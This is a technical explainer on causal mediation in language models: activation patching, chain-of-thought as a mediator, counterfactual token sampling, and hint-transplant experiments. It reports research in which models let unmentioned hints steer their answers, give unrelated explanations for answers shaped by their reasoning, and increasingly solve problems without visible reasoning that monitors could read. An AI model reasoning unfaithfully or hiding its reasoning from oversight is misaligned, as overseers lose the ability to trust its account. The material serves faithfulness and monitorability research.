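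The cost of this approach rises quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but more than 10⁴³ possible subsets. Wang and colleagues faced the problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K a subset of the circuit's heads. The circuit is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every K, which means that the circuit and the model respond alike to every removal. With 26 heads there are already 67 million subsets, so the researchers sampled. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A search that added heads to K one at a time, to make the difference as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Even this unusually careful analysis therefore missed something substantial, and the subsets that revealed it mixed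 heads from several groups in no obvious pattern.

### Necessity, sufficiency and location

As Pearl does for TIE and PIE, Heimersheim and Nanda link noising to necessity and denoising to sufficiency. Each result supports a narrower statement than those words suggest:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large TIE | With everything else intact, the model needs this activation | Whether the component produces the answer or supplies something that others need |
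| Small TIE | The model can manage without this activation | Whether the component normally does the work and others compensate |
| Large PIE | This activation restores the behaviour in the corrupted run | Which earlier components produced the activation |
| Small PIE | This activation is not enough by itself | Whether the behaviour needs it in combination with others |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the third row with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but this doesn't show that the neuron acts alone, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head has no effect, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising can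 therefore succeed with a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes, whereas noising also identifies the steps before it.

Claims about sets of components need their own experiments. If a behaviour survives when a researcher noises everything outside a proposed circuit, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour on the prompts tested. It may not be the only mechanism, because other components could produce the same behaviour on their own, as in an OR gate. To rule that out, the researcher has to remove the circuit, or parts of it, and check that the behaviour disappears.

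Patching scores give even weaker support for claims about where a behaviour is located. A large score in either direction shows that a component carries information about the difference between the two prompts, and that later layers use this information given the state the experiment put the rest of the network in. It does not show that the behaviour resides in that component, or that the component would matter as much with another corrupted prompt. For head 9.9, the scores support the claim that inserting its clean output into a run on unrelated names raises the logit difference by 2.575, and that replacing its output in the original run lowers the difference by 0.294. Either number is incomplete as a description of the head's contribution unless the run is named.

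## Reasoning text as a mediator between prompt and answer

When a model reasons before it answers, the prompt can influence the answer in two ways. It affects what the model writes, and that text then affects the answer. It also stays in the model's context, so the model can still attend to it when generating the answer:

prompt → reasoning → answer

prompt → answer

The second arrow is the direct path from prompt to answer. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a study of chemistry problems, notes that written reasoning is not the only route to the answer, because the model still has access to the question.

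Because the mediator in this graph is the text alone, the direct path includes any influence of the prompt on the answer that doesn't depend on changing the words of the reasoning. If a researcher changes the prompt but keeps those words fixed, the model recomputes the keys and values at every reasoning token, and these can carry information from the new prompt to the answer. This influence is direct here, but it would be indirect in an experiment that patched the activations at those positions.

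Answers sometimes change when the reasoning does not support the change. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines models under adversarial pressure. When Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning was still correct in about half of cases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share was 32%. The paper attributes the lower figure to the format of these problems, where the answer is the last step of the calculation.

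### The effects with reasoning as the mediator

Let x′ be a plain question and x the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. R(x) is the reasoning the model generates after x, and Y(x′, R(x)) is the probability of option B when that reasoning follows the plain question. The effects are the same comparisons as before, with R as the mediator. Placing hinted reasoning after the plain prompt corresponds to denoising and gives

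PIE = Y(x′, R(x)) − Y(x′, R(x′))

Placing plain reasoning after the hinted prompt corresponds to noising and gives

TIE = Y(x, R(x)) − Y(x, R(x′))

In an invented example, the hint raises the probability of option B from 20% to 60%. The two mixed conditions give 50% and 25%:

| | Plain reasoning | Hinted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 50% |
| Hinted prompt | 25% | 60% |

The total effect is 40 percentage points. Changing only the reasoning gives PIE = 50 − 20 = 30 points, and changing only the prompt gives PDE = 25 − 20 = 5. The interaction is 60 − 25 − 50 + 20 = 5, so TIE = 30 + 5 = 35. The reasoning accounts for 75% of the hint's effect by PIE and 87.5% by TIE. The interaction would be positive if, for example, the model accepted a weak argument for option B more readily when the professor's remark was in the prompt.

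### How text differs from an activation

An attention head's output at one position is a single vector, which the model computes in one step, but a chain of thought may contain hundreds of sentences. An indirect effect for the whole chain does not show which sentences affected the answer.

Each sentence can also affect the ones after it, so if a researcher replaces the fifth sentence, the model may write a different sixth one. Letting the model rewrite everything after the replacement measures the sentence's total effect on the answer, including its effect through later sentences. If the researcher keeps the later sentences unchanged, the experiment measures only the direct effect, and those sentences may refer to something the replacement removed.

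Because the model samples its reasoning, every entry in the table above is also an average over many runs, with sampling error.

Researchers can read reasoning text and edit it by meaning, for example by changing a number in a calculation, whereas the numbers in an activation have no obvious interpretation. Unlike an attention head, the text also contains claims, including claims about why an answer is right, and these can be false even when the text has a large effect on the answer.

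### Early tests of whether the text matters

In one of the first well-known tests, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put hints in the prompt in the form of biased worked examples (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the examples. This shows that the bias had a total effect on the answers and that the reasoning omitted it. The researchers did not move the reasoning to an unbiased prompt, so the test does not show whether the bias acted through the reasoning or directly on the answer.

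In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning but kept the prompt fixed. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 samples of reasoning per question. The samples averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.

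For example, in one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The middle columns of the table show how often the answer changed, averaged over the points at which the researchers intervened.

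| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, yet AQuA was the only task where the answers depended more on the reasoning. The text can therefore determine which answer the model gives without making that answer much more likely to be right.

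Further tests helped explain why reasoning improves accuracy where it does. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time was not responsible. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit probably did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning and let the model write the rest, because the final steps almost always state the answer and the model would have repeated it. The same problem affects any experiment that transplants a complete chain of thought, because much of the indirect effect could come from a final sentence such as "so the answer is B".

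On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. A larger model can answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning, so its answers depend less on the text.

These experiments test whether the reasoning affects the answer. An indirect effect also requires the prompt to affect the reasoning. If a hint does not change what the model writes, none of the hint's effect passes through the text, however strongly the answer depends on that text. Measuring mediation therefore requires reasoning generated from two prompts.

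### Swapping reasoning between questions

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured direct and indirect effects in twelve language models. They paired each question with an altered version. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" The reasoning for the Vulcan question contrasts a sea god with a god of fire, while the reasoning for the Neptune question describes two sea gods. If the model answers the Vulcan question from the reasoning text alone, giving it the Neptune reasoning should change the answer from no to yes.

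They measured each effect as a drop in accuracy on the original question, so their indirect and direct effects are PIE and PDE with the sign reversed. The table gives both in percentage points for two OpenAI models.

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
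| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that language models do not reliably use their reasoning, but the maths results allow a more favourable interpretation. When GPT-4 received altered steps, it often treated them as wrong and went on to write correct ones. A low indirect effect can therefore mean either that the model disregarded the text, or that it checked the text against the question and sensibly rejected it because the two did not match.

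For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the team used reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the results "controlled" effects, which are different from the controlled direct effects of causal inference.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by choosing tasks where the intermediate text determines a single correct result. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item in a rubric true or false, and the grade is the weighted total. Flipping one of these marks should change the grade by a known amount. The researchers tested twelve models on four such tasks, with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models switched off.

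Before any edit, the models' answers usually agreed with their intermediate text on two of the four tasks, grading and fact-checking. But on three of the four, the share of cases where they agreed both before and after an edit was on average 18 to 23 points lower than the share where they agreed before it. The largest gap was on a task where the model traces a short computer program and predicts its output. Qwen3-235B's prediction matched its original trace in 74% of cases, but it matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the real output and ignore the edited value.

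Part of the gap arose because the models had difficulty calculating the result from their intermediate text. When an external tool did this step, most of the gap disappeared. Somov and colleagues describe the text as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators", which fits their results well. But the intermediate text consisted of short, structured notes, and long free-form reasoning may behave differently.

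### Effects that depend on the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, returned to hints and separated the two paths. They studied reasoning that did not mention the hint and measured the probability of the hinted answer. Their natural direct and indirect effects are PDE and PIE. They used three kinds of hint:

- a statement that a Stanford professor favours an option;
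- metadata in the prompt that gives an answer in code;
- black squares that mark the correct option in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, so the unmentioned hint was affecting the answer partly through the text. The direct effect was larger for Google's gemma-3-4b on two of the question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Meta's Llama-3-8B on two. Across models, the direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals an answer, which the model can then justify, whereas the subtler squares influence the reasoning itself.

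For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata was negative on both question sets tested. Reasoning the model had written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. Yet the same hint had switched the model's answer to the hinted option on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions, so the direct path and the interaction together must have outweighed the text. A separate test is consistent with this. With the metadata still in the prompt, replacing all the reasoning with three dots changed none of the 160 StrategyQA answers that could be tested. When the hint was black squares instead of metadata, the same replacement changed 24 of 51 answers.

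A negative indirect effect makes a percentage mediated misleading, because the direct share would exceed 100%. The two formulas also use only three of the four outcomes. They omit the one in which the hinted reasoning follows the hinted prompt, so they do not give INT or TIE.

The interaction may well be substantial. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares reasoning with and without a cue that suggests an answer. In 58 of 100 examples, the cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one. In those examples, the model wrote about as many steps with the cue as without it, but far fewer of them affected the answer. If a cue weakens the link between reasoning and answer in this way, PIE could overstate how much the reasoning contributes when the cue is present, because it measures that link under the plain prompt.

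### A regression on résumés

Researchers can also estimate mediation without moving any text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or White woman or man. The reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. The team selected eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied and generated 500 responses for each résumé and name.

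They grouped similar sentences, such as those calling the candidate overqualified, and fitted a regression for each résumé comparing the Black woman's name with the White man's. In simplified form:

decision = constant + β · name + γ₁m₁ + … + γ₁₆m₁₆

Here mᵢ is 1 if a sentence of type i appears in the reasoning and 0 otherwise. If the name changes the frequency of that type by αᵢ, the mediated effect in a linear model is the sum of the products αᵢγᵢ, as in path analysis. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

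This is weaker evidence than a transplant because the researchers did not set the sentences independently of the rest of the reasoning. They did control the names, so the name and the decision have no hidden common cause. But a sentence and a decision can both result from something earlier in the same response. Macar and colleagues report that "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision. If the name acted directly on the decision and the model then wrote such a sentence, the regression would attribute the name's effect to the sentence.

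The regression also assumes that a sentence has the same effect whichever name is in the prompt. The 77.5% is best read as the share of the bias that the content of the reasoning can predict.

The team also has some causal evidence. They restarted the model from each sentence and estimated how much each type of sentence changed the chance of an interview. Types with a more positive effect tended to appear more often for the candidate favored by the known bias. The correlation was 0.25, which supports the idea that the bias works partly through the choice of sentences but does not confirm a figure as high as 77.5%. Placing reasoning about one candidate after the other candidate's name would test this directly, provided the researchers first removed names and pronouns from that reasoning.

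### Causal influence and faithfulness

The pure indirect effect (PIE) and total indirect effect (TIE) measure whether reasoning text affects the answer. The text is faithful if it accurately reports what determined the answer. It can be faithful without affecting the answer, or the reverse.

When a prompt contains a hint, the model's reasoning can influence its answer without being faithful. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which helps justify the hinted option. This reasoning makes the model more likely to choose that option but doesn't mention the hint that prompted the reinterpretation.

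Zaman and Srivastava object to calling every such omission unfaithful, because a short explanation cannot include everything that affected the answer. When they sampled more responses to the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b. For the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples made little difference for most models. Incompleteness therefore plausibly explains some omissions. But someone who reads only a response that omits the hint still would not learn that it mattered, and that response is no more accurate because another sample mentions the hint.

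A model's later account of its reasoning can also be wrong. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the reasoning a sentence telling the model to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein. The insertion reduced the share of lists that included the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given.

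When the inserted reason was hatred of humans and the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the reason in only 1% to 18% of cases. They usually gave an unrelated explanation. The reason that influenced the answer is visible in the reasoning text, so the unfaithful part is the later explanation. The inserted sentence was also close to an instruction, so its large effect is weak evidence of how much an ordinary sentence matters.

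Reasoning text can be faithful without influencing the answer. Suppose a model recalls a fact while processing an easy science question, settles on an answer, and then writes down the same fact as its reason. Deleting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still accurately describe how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. To confirm this in a particular case, they would have needed independent knowledge of the model's internal computation, which they did not have.

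The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so more of the prompt's effect on the answer bypasses the reasoning text. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in the institute's tests to solve maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in pretraining and to some changes in architecture.

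## Sampling and the meaning of "what would have happened"

A researcher who repeats a forward pass with one activation changed learns exactly what the model would have computed. Sampled reasoning reintroduces the fundamental problem of causal inference. A run on the hinted prompt x produces one chain of thought, R(x). The plain prompt x′ could have produced many different chains, and an ordinary run does not determine which of them is the counterpart of R(x).

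### Answers that turn on one token

The choice of chain can matter a great deal. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, single tokens where a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. At each token of a response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 rollouts from it, which are sampled continuations of a fixed starting text. This showed how the distribution of final answers changed from one token to the next.

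In one response, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost all later rollouts ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Some forks occurred at tokens that look unimportant. In a maths problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it did not.

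A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on exam questions, 27% on school maths and none on coin-flip puzzles. These percentages are rough, since most tasks had only about 30 questions. Still, if one run on each of two prompts gives different answers, the prompts may not be the reason, because two runs on the same prompt could also have differed.

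### Replaying the randomness

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) distinguishes two questions that language model researchers often confuse. The interventional question is how the distribution of outputs shifts when someone changes the prompt or the model. The counterfactual question is what one particular output would have been if the change had already been in place.

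*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone replaces "blue" with "purple" and samples the rest again, they get one draw from the interventional distribution, in which the model might thank the user for asking. The counterfactual continuation reuses the randomness from the original sampling, so the model might instead say that purple is the colour of lavender.

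Keeping the randomness requires a sampler that separates it from the model's probabilities. Both teams use the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For each token v in the vocabulary, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise value g(v) = −log(−log u). These values follow the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability, giving log p(v) + g(v).
3. Output the token with the highest total.

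This procedure selects each token with probability p(v), so the output has the same distribution as ordinary sampling, but once the noise is fixed, the text is determined. To generate a counterfactual, the researcher changes the prompt or a token, keeps the same noise, and repeats steps 2 and 3 at each later position.

In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the vocabulary has two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the sampler outputs A. A change to the prompt then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. A won the first time because

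g(B) − g(A) < log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

With the new probabilities, A wins whenever the same difference is below log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so if the original token was A, the counterfactual is certain to be A too. Fresh noise would give B 30% of the time, even though the change made B less likely. If the original token was B, the counterfactual is B in 75% of cases and A in 25%. The overall frequency of A is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, which matches its new probability.

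Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. A different token can be sampled only if the change raised its probability relative to the original token's. They tested the method on two models with 8 billion parameters by replacing one token in a response and regenerating the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the old noise than when they drew new noise. But renaming the heroine of a short story from Lyra to Maeve left the next sentence unchanged and turned the sad ending into a happy one.

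Someone who has only the text does not know the noise used to sample it, but Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to draw noise values that reproduce the text exactly. At each position, they compute the logits and draw the observed token's total (its logit plus its noise) from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(logit). They then draw a total for every other token, on the condition that it is lower than the observed token's. Subtracting the logits from these totals gives the noise. Many other noise values would also reproduce the text, so repeating the procedure can give a different counterfactual.

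They used the method to look for side effects of model editing. After an edit to change the Louvre's location in the model from Paris to Rome, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308 became one about Pope Hadrian in 1108. Only 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences about the Louvre placed it in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris.

### Limits of token-level counterfactuals

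The Gumbel sampler is one of many that give the right probabilities. Another divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities, draws one random number, and outputs the token whose segment contains it. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the number is 0.65, which selects B. If the probabilities change to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the segments shift and 0.65 selects C. The Gumbel sampler would have kept B, because B's probability rose as much as C's. For any given prompt, each token is equally likely under both samplers, so no experiment on the model's outputs can show which counterfactual is correct.

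Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel model mainly because it is simple and has long been used in research on decision-making. The model also has a practical justification. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a version of Gumbel-max. If someone saved the random state of such a run, a counterfactual question about it has a definite answer, although that answer depends on the software as well as the model.

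In other applications, no such run took place. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) recovers noise from essays that students wrote and replays it to generate improved versions. The noise keeps each new version similar to the original, but it does not describe how the student wrote.

Another limitation is that the noise is matched to the text by position, so the 50th set of noise values always applies to the 50th token. If the counterfactual text has one extra word, the noise that selected a number in the original may now apply to the word before it. From then on, the old noise is hardly better than fresh noise. Ravfogel and colleagues generated at most 25 tokens per sentence in their tests of side effects, and still found that small differences accumulate quickly. In a chain of thought with thousands of tokens, most of the "counterfactual" text would probably be just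 another sample.

Even when positions match, the same token can mean something different in the counterfactual. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise favours the token "2", and so favours a reckless choice even though the original one was cautious. If the sampler considers only the listed options, an option that is new in the second scene has no noise value to replay.

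Their alternative is to preserve a feature of the action's meaning, such as caution, and then sample an action that fits. They tested this on 250 biographies by altering GPT-2 XL's internal states to make male biographies more like female ones. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and in 4% with their method. The test favours their method because it uses the profession to generate the new text. If the model associates gender with profession, a change of profession may be a real effect of the intervention, and preserving the profession would hide it.

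### Drawing the reasoning from a distribution

Most questions about mediation do not require knowing what one run would have said. A researcher can generate many chains of thought from the plain prompt, place each one after the hinted prompt, and average the answers. Let G(x′) be a random draw from the distribution of R(x′). The interventional indirect effect is

IIE = E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x, G(x′))]

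This is the approach described earlier for aspirin. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) showed how to formulate direct and indirect effects without counterfactuals. The estimand (the quantity the experiment estimates) differs from the total indirect effect (TIE), which compares each run with its own counterpart before averaging. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that interventional effects start instead from groups that share the same background characteristics.

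The difference can be large. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves that the interventional effect can be non-zero even when the mediator transmits no effect for any individual. The same can happen with reasoning text. Suppose that on half of all questions, a hint adds a certain sentence to the reasoning, but the answer doesn't depend on it. On the other half, the sentence would determine the answer, but the hint doesn't affect whether it appears. The hint then has no effect through the sentence on any question. If a researcher pools the questions and inserts the sentence at random with its overall frequency, the hint raises that frequency by ½ and the sentence changes the answer by ½ on average, so the interventional effect is ¼.

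Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, give a formula for the gap when researchers randomise the treatment and the mediator is either present (M = 1) or absent (M = 0):

TIE − IIE = Cov(M(x) − M(x′), Y(x, 1) − Y(x, 0))

The covariance in the example is −¼ because the hint changes the sentence only in cases where the sentence doesn't affect the answer. In the paper's simulations, the two effects sometimes had opposite signs.

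For a complete chain of thought and a fixed pair of prompts, the two effects should be equal on average. Yu and colleagues note that they coincide under cross-world independence, which trials on people have to assume. Here it holds because the random draws that produce the answer are independent of those that produced the reasoning. Transplanting the whole reasoning can therefore estimate the average TIE without a model of the noise.

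The argument does not extend to a single sentence in the middle of the reasoning. The prompt also affects earlier sentences, which influence both that sentence and the answer, so they are recanting witnesses. Drawing the sentence at random removes its dependence on those earlier sentences and can change the result.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

If a fraction p of n independent rollouts end in a given answer, the standard error of that fraction is

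SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 rollouts and p = 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction.

In the invented example of the professor's hint, changing only the reasoning raised the probability of option B from 20% to 50%. A hundred rollouts per condition would easily be enough to detect that change. The interaction was 5 points, but because it combines all four rates, its standard error with the same number of rollouts would be about 9 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,340 rollouts per condition.

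These figures assume that each rollout has its own chain of reasoning. Suppose a researcher instead generates ten chains and samples ten answers from each. If each chain practically determines its answer, the 100 answers amount to only ten independent results, and the standard error is 16 points rather than 5.

Studying every sentence in a 150-sentence chain, with 100 rollouts from each, requires 15,000 generations. Each sentence's importance score depends on differences between rates estimated from these rollouts. Even if no sentence mattered, about seven of the 150 comparisons would show a difference of more than 14 percentage points by chance.

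Using the same noise in both conditions can reduce the cost. For two outcomes X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

In the example with tokens A and B, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 with separate noise. With shared noise, the outputs differ in only 10% of draws, and the variance falls to 0.09. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models on standard benchmarks this way and needed up to 75% fewer samples. The average difference is the same whichever sampler they use, so the reduction does not depend on having the right counterfactual. The reduction is probably smaller for long reasoning, where the texts soon diverge.

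Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, reduce the sampling needed by using information from neighbouring positions. With up to 1,000 rollouts at every token, they found that most of the jumps in smaller samples were sampling noise, but some sharp forks remained. They therefore detect likely forks first, then smooth the results by averaging between forks. When they sampled every fourth token, 30 rollouts with smoothing were about as accurate as 100 without it. Smoothing did not help at the largest forks, and sampling only every 16 tokens mostly missed the forks. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, with continuations of at most 1,536 tokens, so the reduction in sampling may differ for longer reasoning.

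## Moving reasoning from one prompt to another

The closest textual counterpart to an activation patch is to generate reasoning under one prompt, place part of it after another prompt, and let the model continue. Macar and colleagues, who ran the résumé study described earlier, also did this with hints to learn how a hint changes an answer when the reasoning never mentions it.

### A hint transplant, step by step

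They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and multiple-choice exam questions. Each hint favoured a wrong option, for example by adding that a professor thinks the answer is B. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model 100 times on each question with the hint and 100 times without it. Keep 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points.
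2. For each question, pick one chain of thought that ends in the hinted answer but does not mention the hint.
3. Cut the chain after sentence i and place the first i sentences after the question without the hint.
4. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every sentence in the chain.

An earlier post about the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (2025), illustrates the calculation with a 30-sentence chain. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time on the plain question and 30% of the time when it continues from the first eight sentences of the chain, those eight sentences add 20 percentage points.

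In the actual chains, the hinted answer became more likely as the transplanted text got longer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also did not immediately reject the reasoning, even though the prompt no longer contained the hint that had influenced it.

The hint also changed the style of the reasoning. The word "Wait", which this model often uses when it begins to reconsider a step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. According to the post, words such as "maybe" and "alternatively" also became rarer. A classifier given only word frequencies could distinguish hinted from unhinted chains with 65% to 75% accuracy.

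### What the rising curve measures

The experiment estimates a pure indirect effect. With x′ for the plain question and x for the hinted one, as before, and Rᵢ(x) for the first i sentences of the hinted chain, it is

PIEᵢ = Y(x′, Rᵢ(x)) − Y(x′, R(x′))

The estimate applies only to chains that ended in the hinted answer. In the earlier invented example, a hint raises the probability of option B from 20% to 60%, so its total effect is 40 points. If hinted chains that end in B almost always lead to B when placed after the plain question, transplanting only those chains will raise the probability of B by nearly 80 points. To estimate the average PIE, researchers would have to transplant a random sample of hinted chains, including those in which the model rejected the hint.

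Choosing chains by their endings also produces a rising curve when there is no hint at all. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model will answer B, given the first i sentences of a chain it wrote for the plain question. The next sentence can raise or lower this probability, but on average it leaves it unchanged. Among the chains that end in B, however, the average after the next sentence is

pᵢ + Var(pᵢ₊₁) / pᵢ

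For example, suppose pᵢ is 0.5 and the next sentence moves it to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. Of the chains that end in B, 70% passed through 0.7 and 30% through 0.3, so their average is 0.58. We should therefore expect a gradual rise in any chain picked because it ended in B.

An informal replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, supports this. It transplanted the 14B model's hinted chains into two smaller models, then did the same with chains the 14B model had written without a hint that ended in the correct answer. The table shows how often each model gave the chain's answer before the transplant and after receiving the complete chain.

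| Model that continues | Hinted chains | Correct chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B (original) | 30% → 99% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 30% → 93% | 33% → 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30% → 77% | 36% → 84% |

Correct chains shifted the answers about as much as hinted ones did, so a large shift does not show that a hint biased the chain. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes did not follow the reasoning it was given, depending on which answer it already tended to give. On seven of 35 questions, it usually followed the correct reasoning but not the hinted reasoning. It had almost never given the hinted answer to those questions on its own. On six others, it followed the hinted reasoning but usually not the correct reasoning, and it had rarely given the correct answer to those questions on its own.

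The 40 questions are not typical, since Macar and colleagues note that hints leave the model's answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. With only 100 samples per condition, some questions may have passed the 10-point threshold by chance. According to the replication, the released data also contained 47 problems but only 38 different questions.

Finally, Macar and colleagues transplanted reasoning in only one direction. They did not place plain reasoning after the hinted question, a condition that would have measured the total indirect effect (TIE). Without it, the experiment cannot show how strongly the hint and the reasoning interact.

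Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant with the same 14B model and two kinds of misleading sentence. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They used 20 chains for each kind, none of which mentioned the misleading sentence, and sampled 30 answers at each cut.

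The probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the chain with fabricated evidence, compared with 72% with a bare assertion. The difference is plausible because a false clinical claim can affect how the model interprets the case from the start, whereas an assertion gives it nothing to reason with. But Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that the later rise may partly reflect when the model normally commits to an answer. To test this, they would have needed to transplant comparable chains written without any misleading sentence.

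### Nudged reasoning or justification after the fact

Macar and colleagues call the hinted chains "nudged reasoning". While reasoning, a model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check. They argue that the hint slightly shifts many of these choices. For example, it might raise the probability of a sentence that supports the hinted answer from 5% to 10%. Over a whole chain, these shifts can change the answer.

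The gradual curve does not rule out the usual alternative, that the model settles on the hinted answer at the start and then writes a justification for it. A model that had chosen B before writing anything would still write its arguments one sentence at a time. Each argument could then make B a little more likely when another run of the model receives those sentences without the hint.

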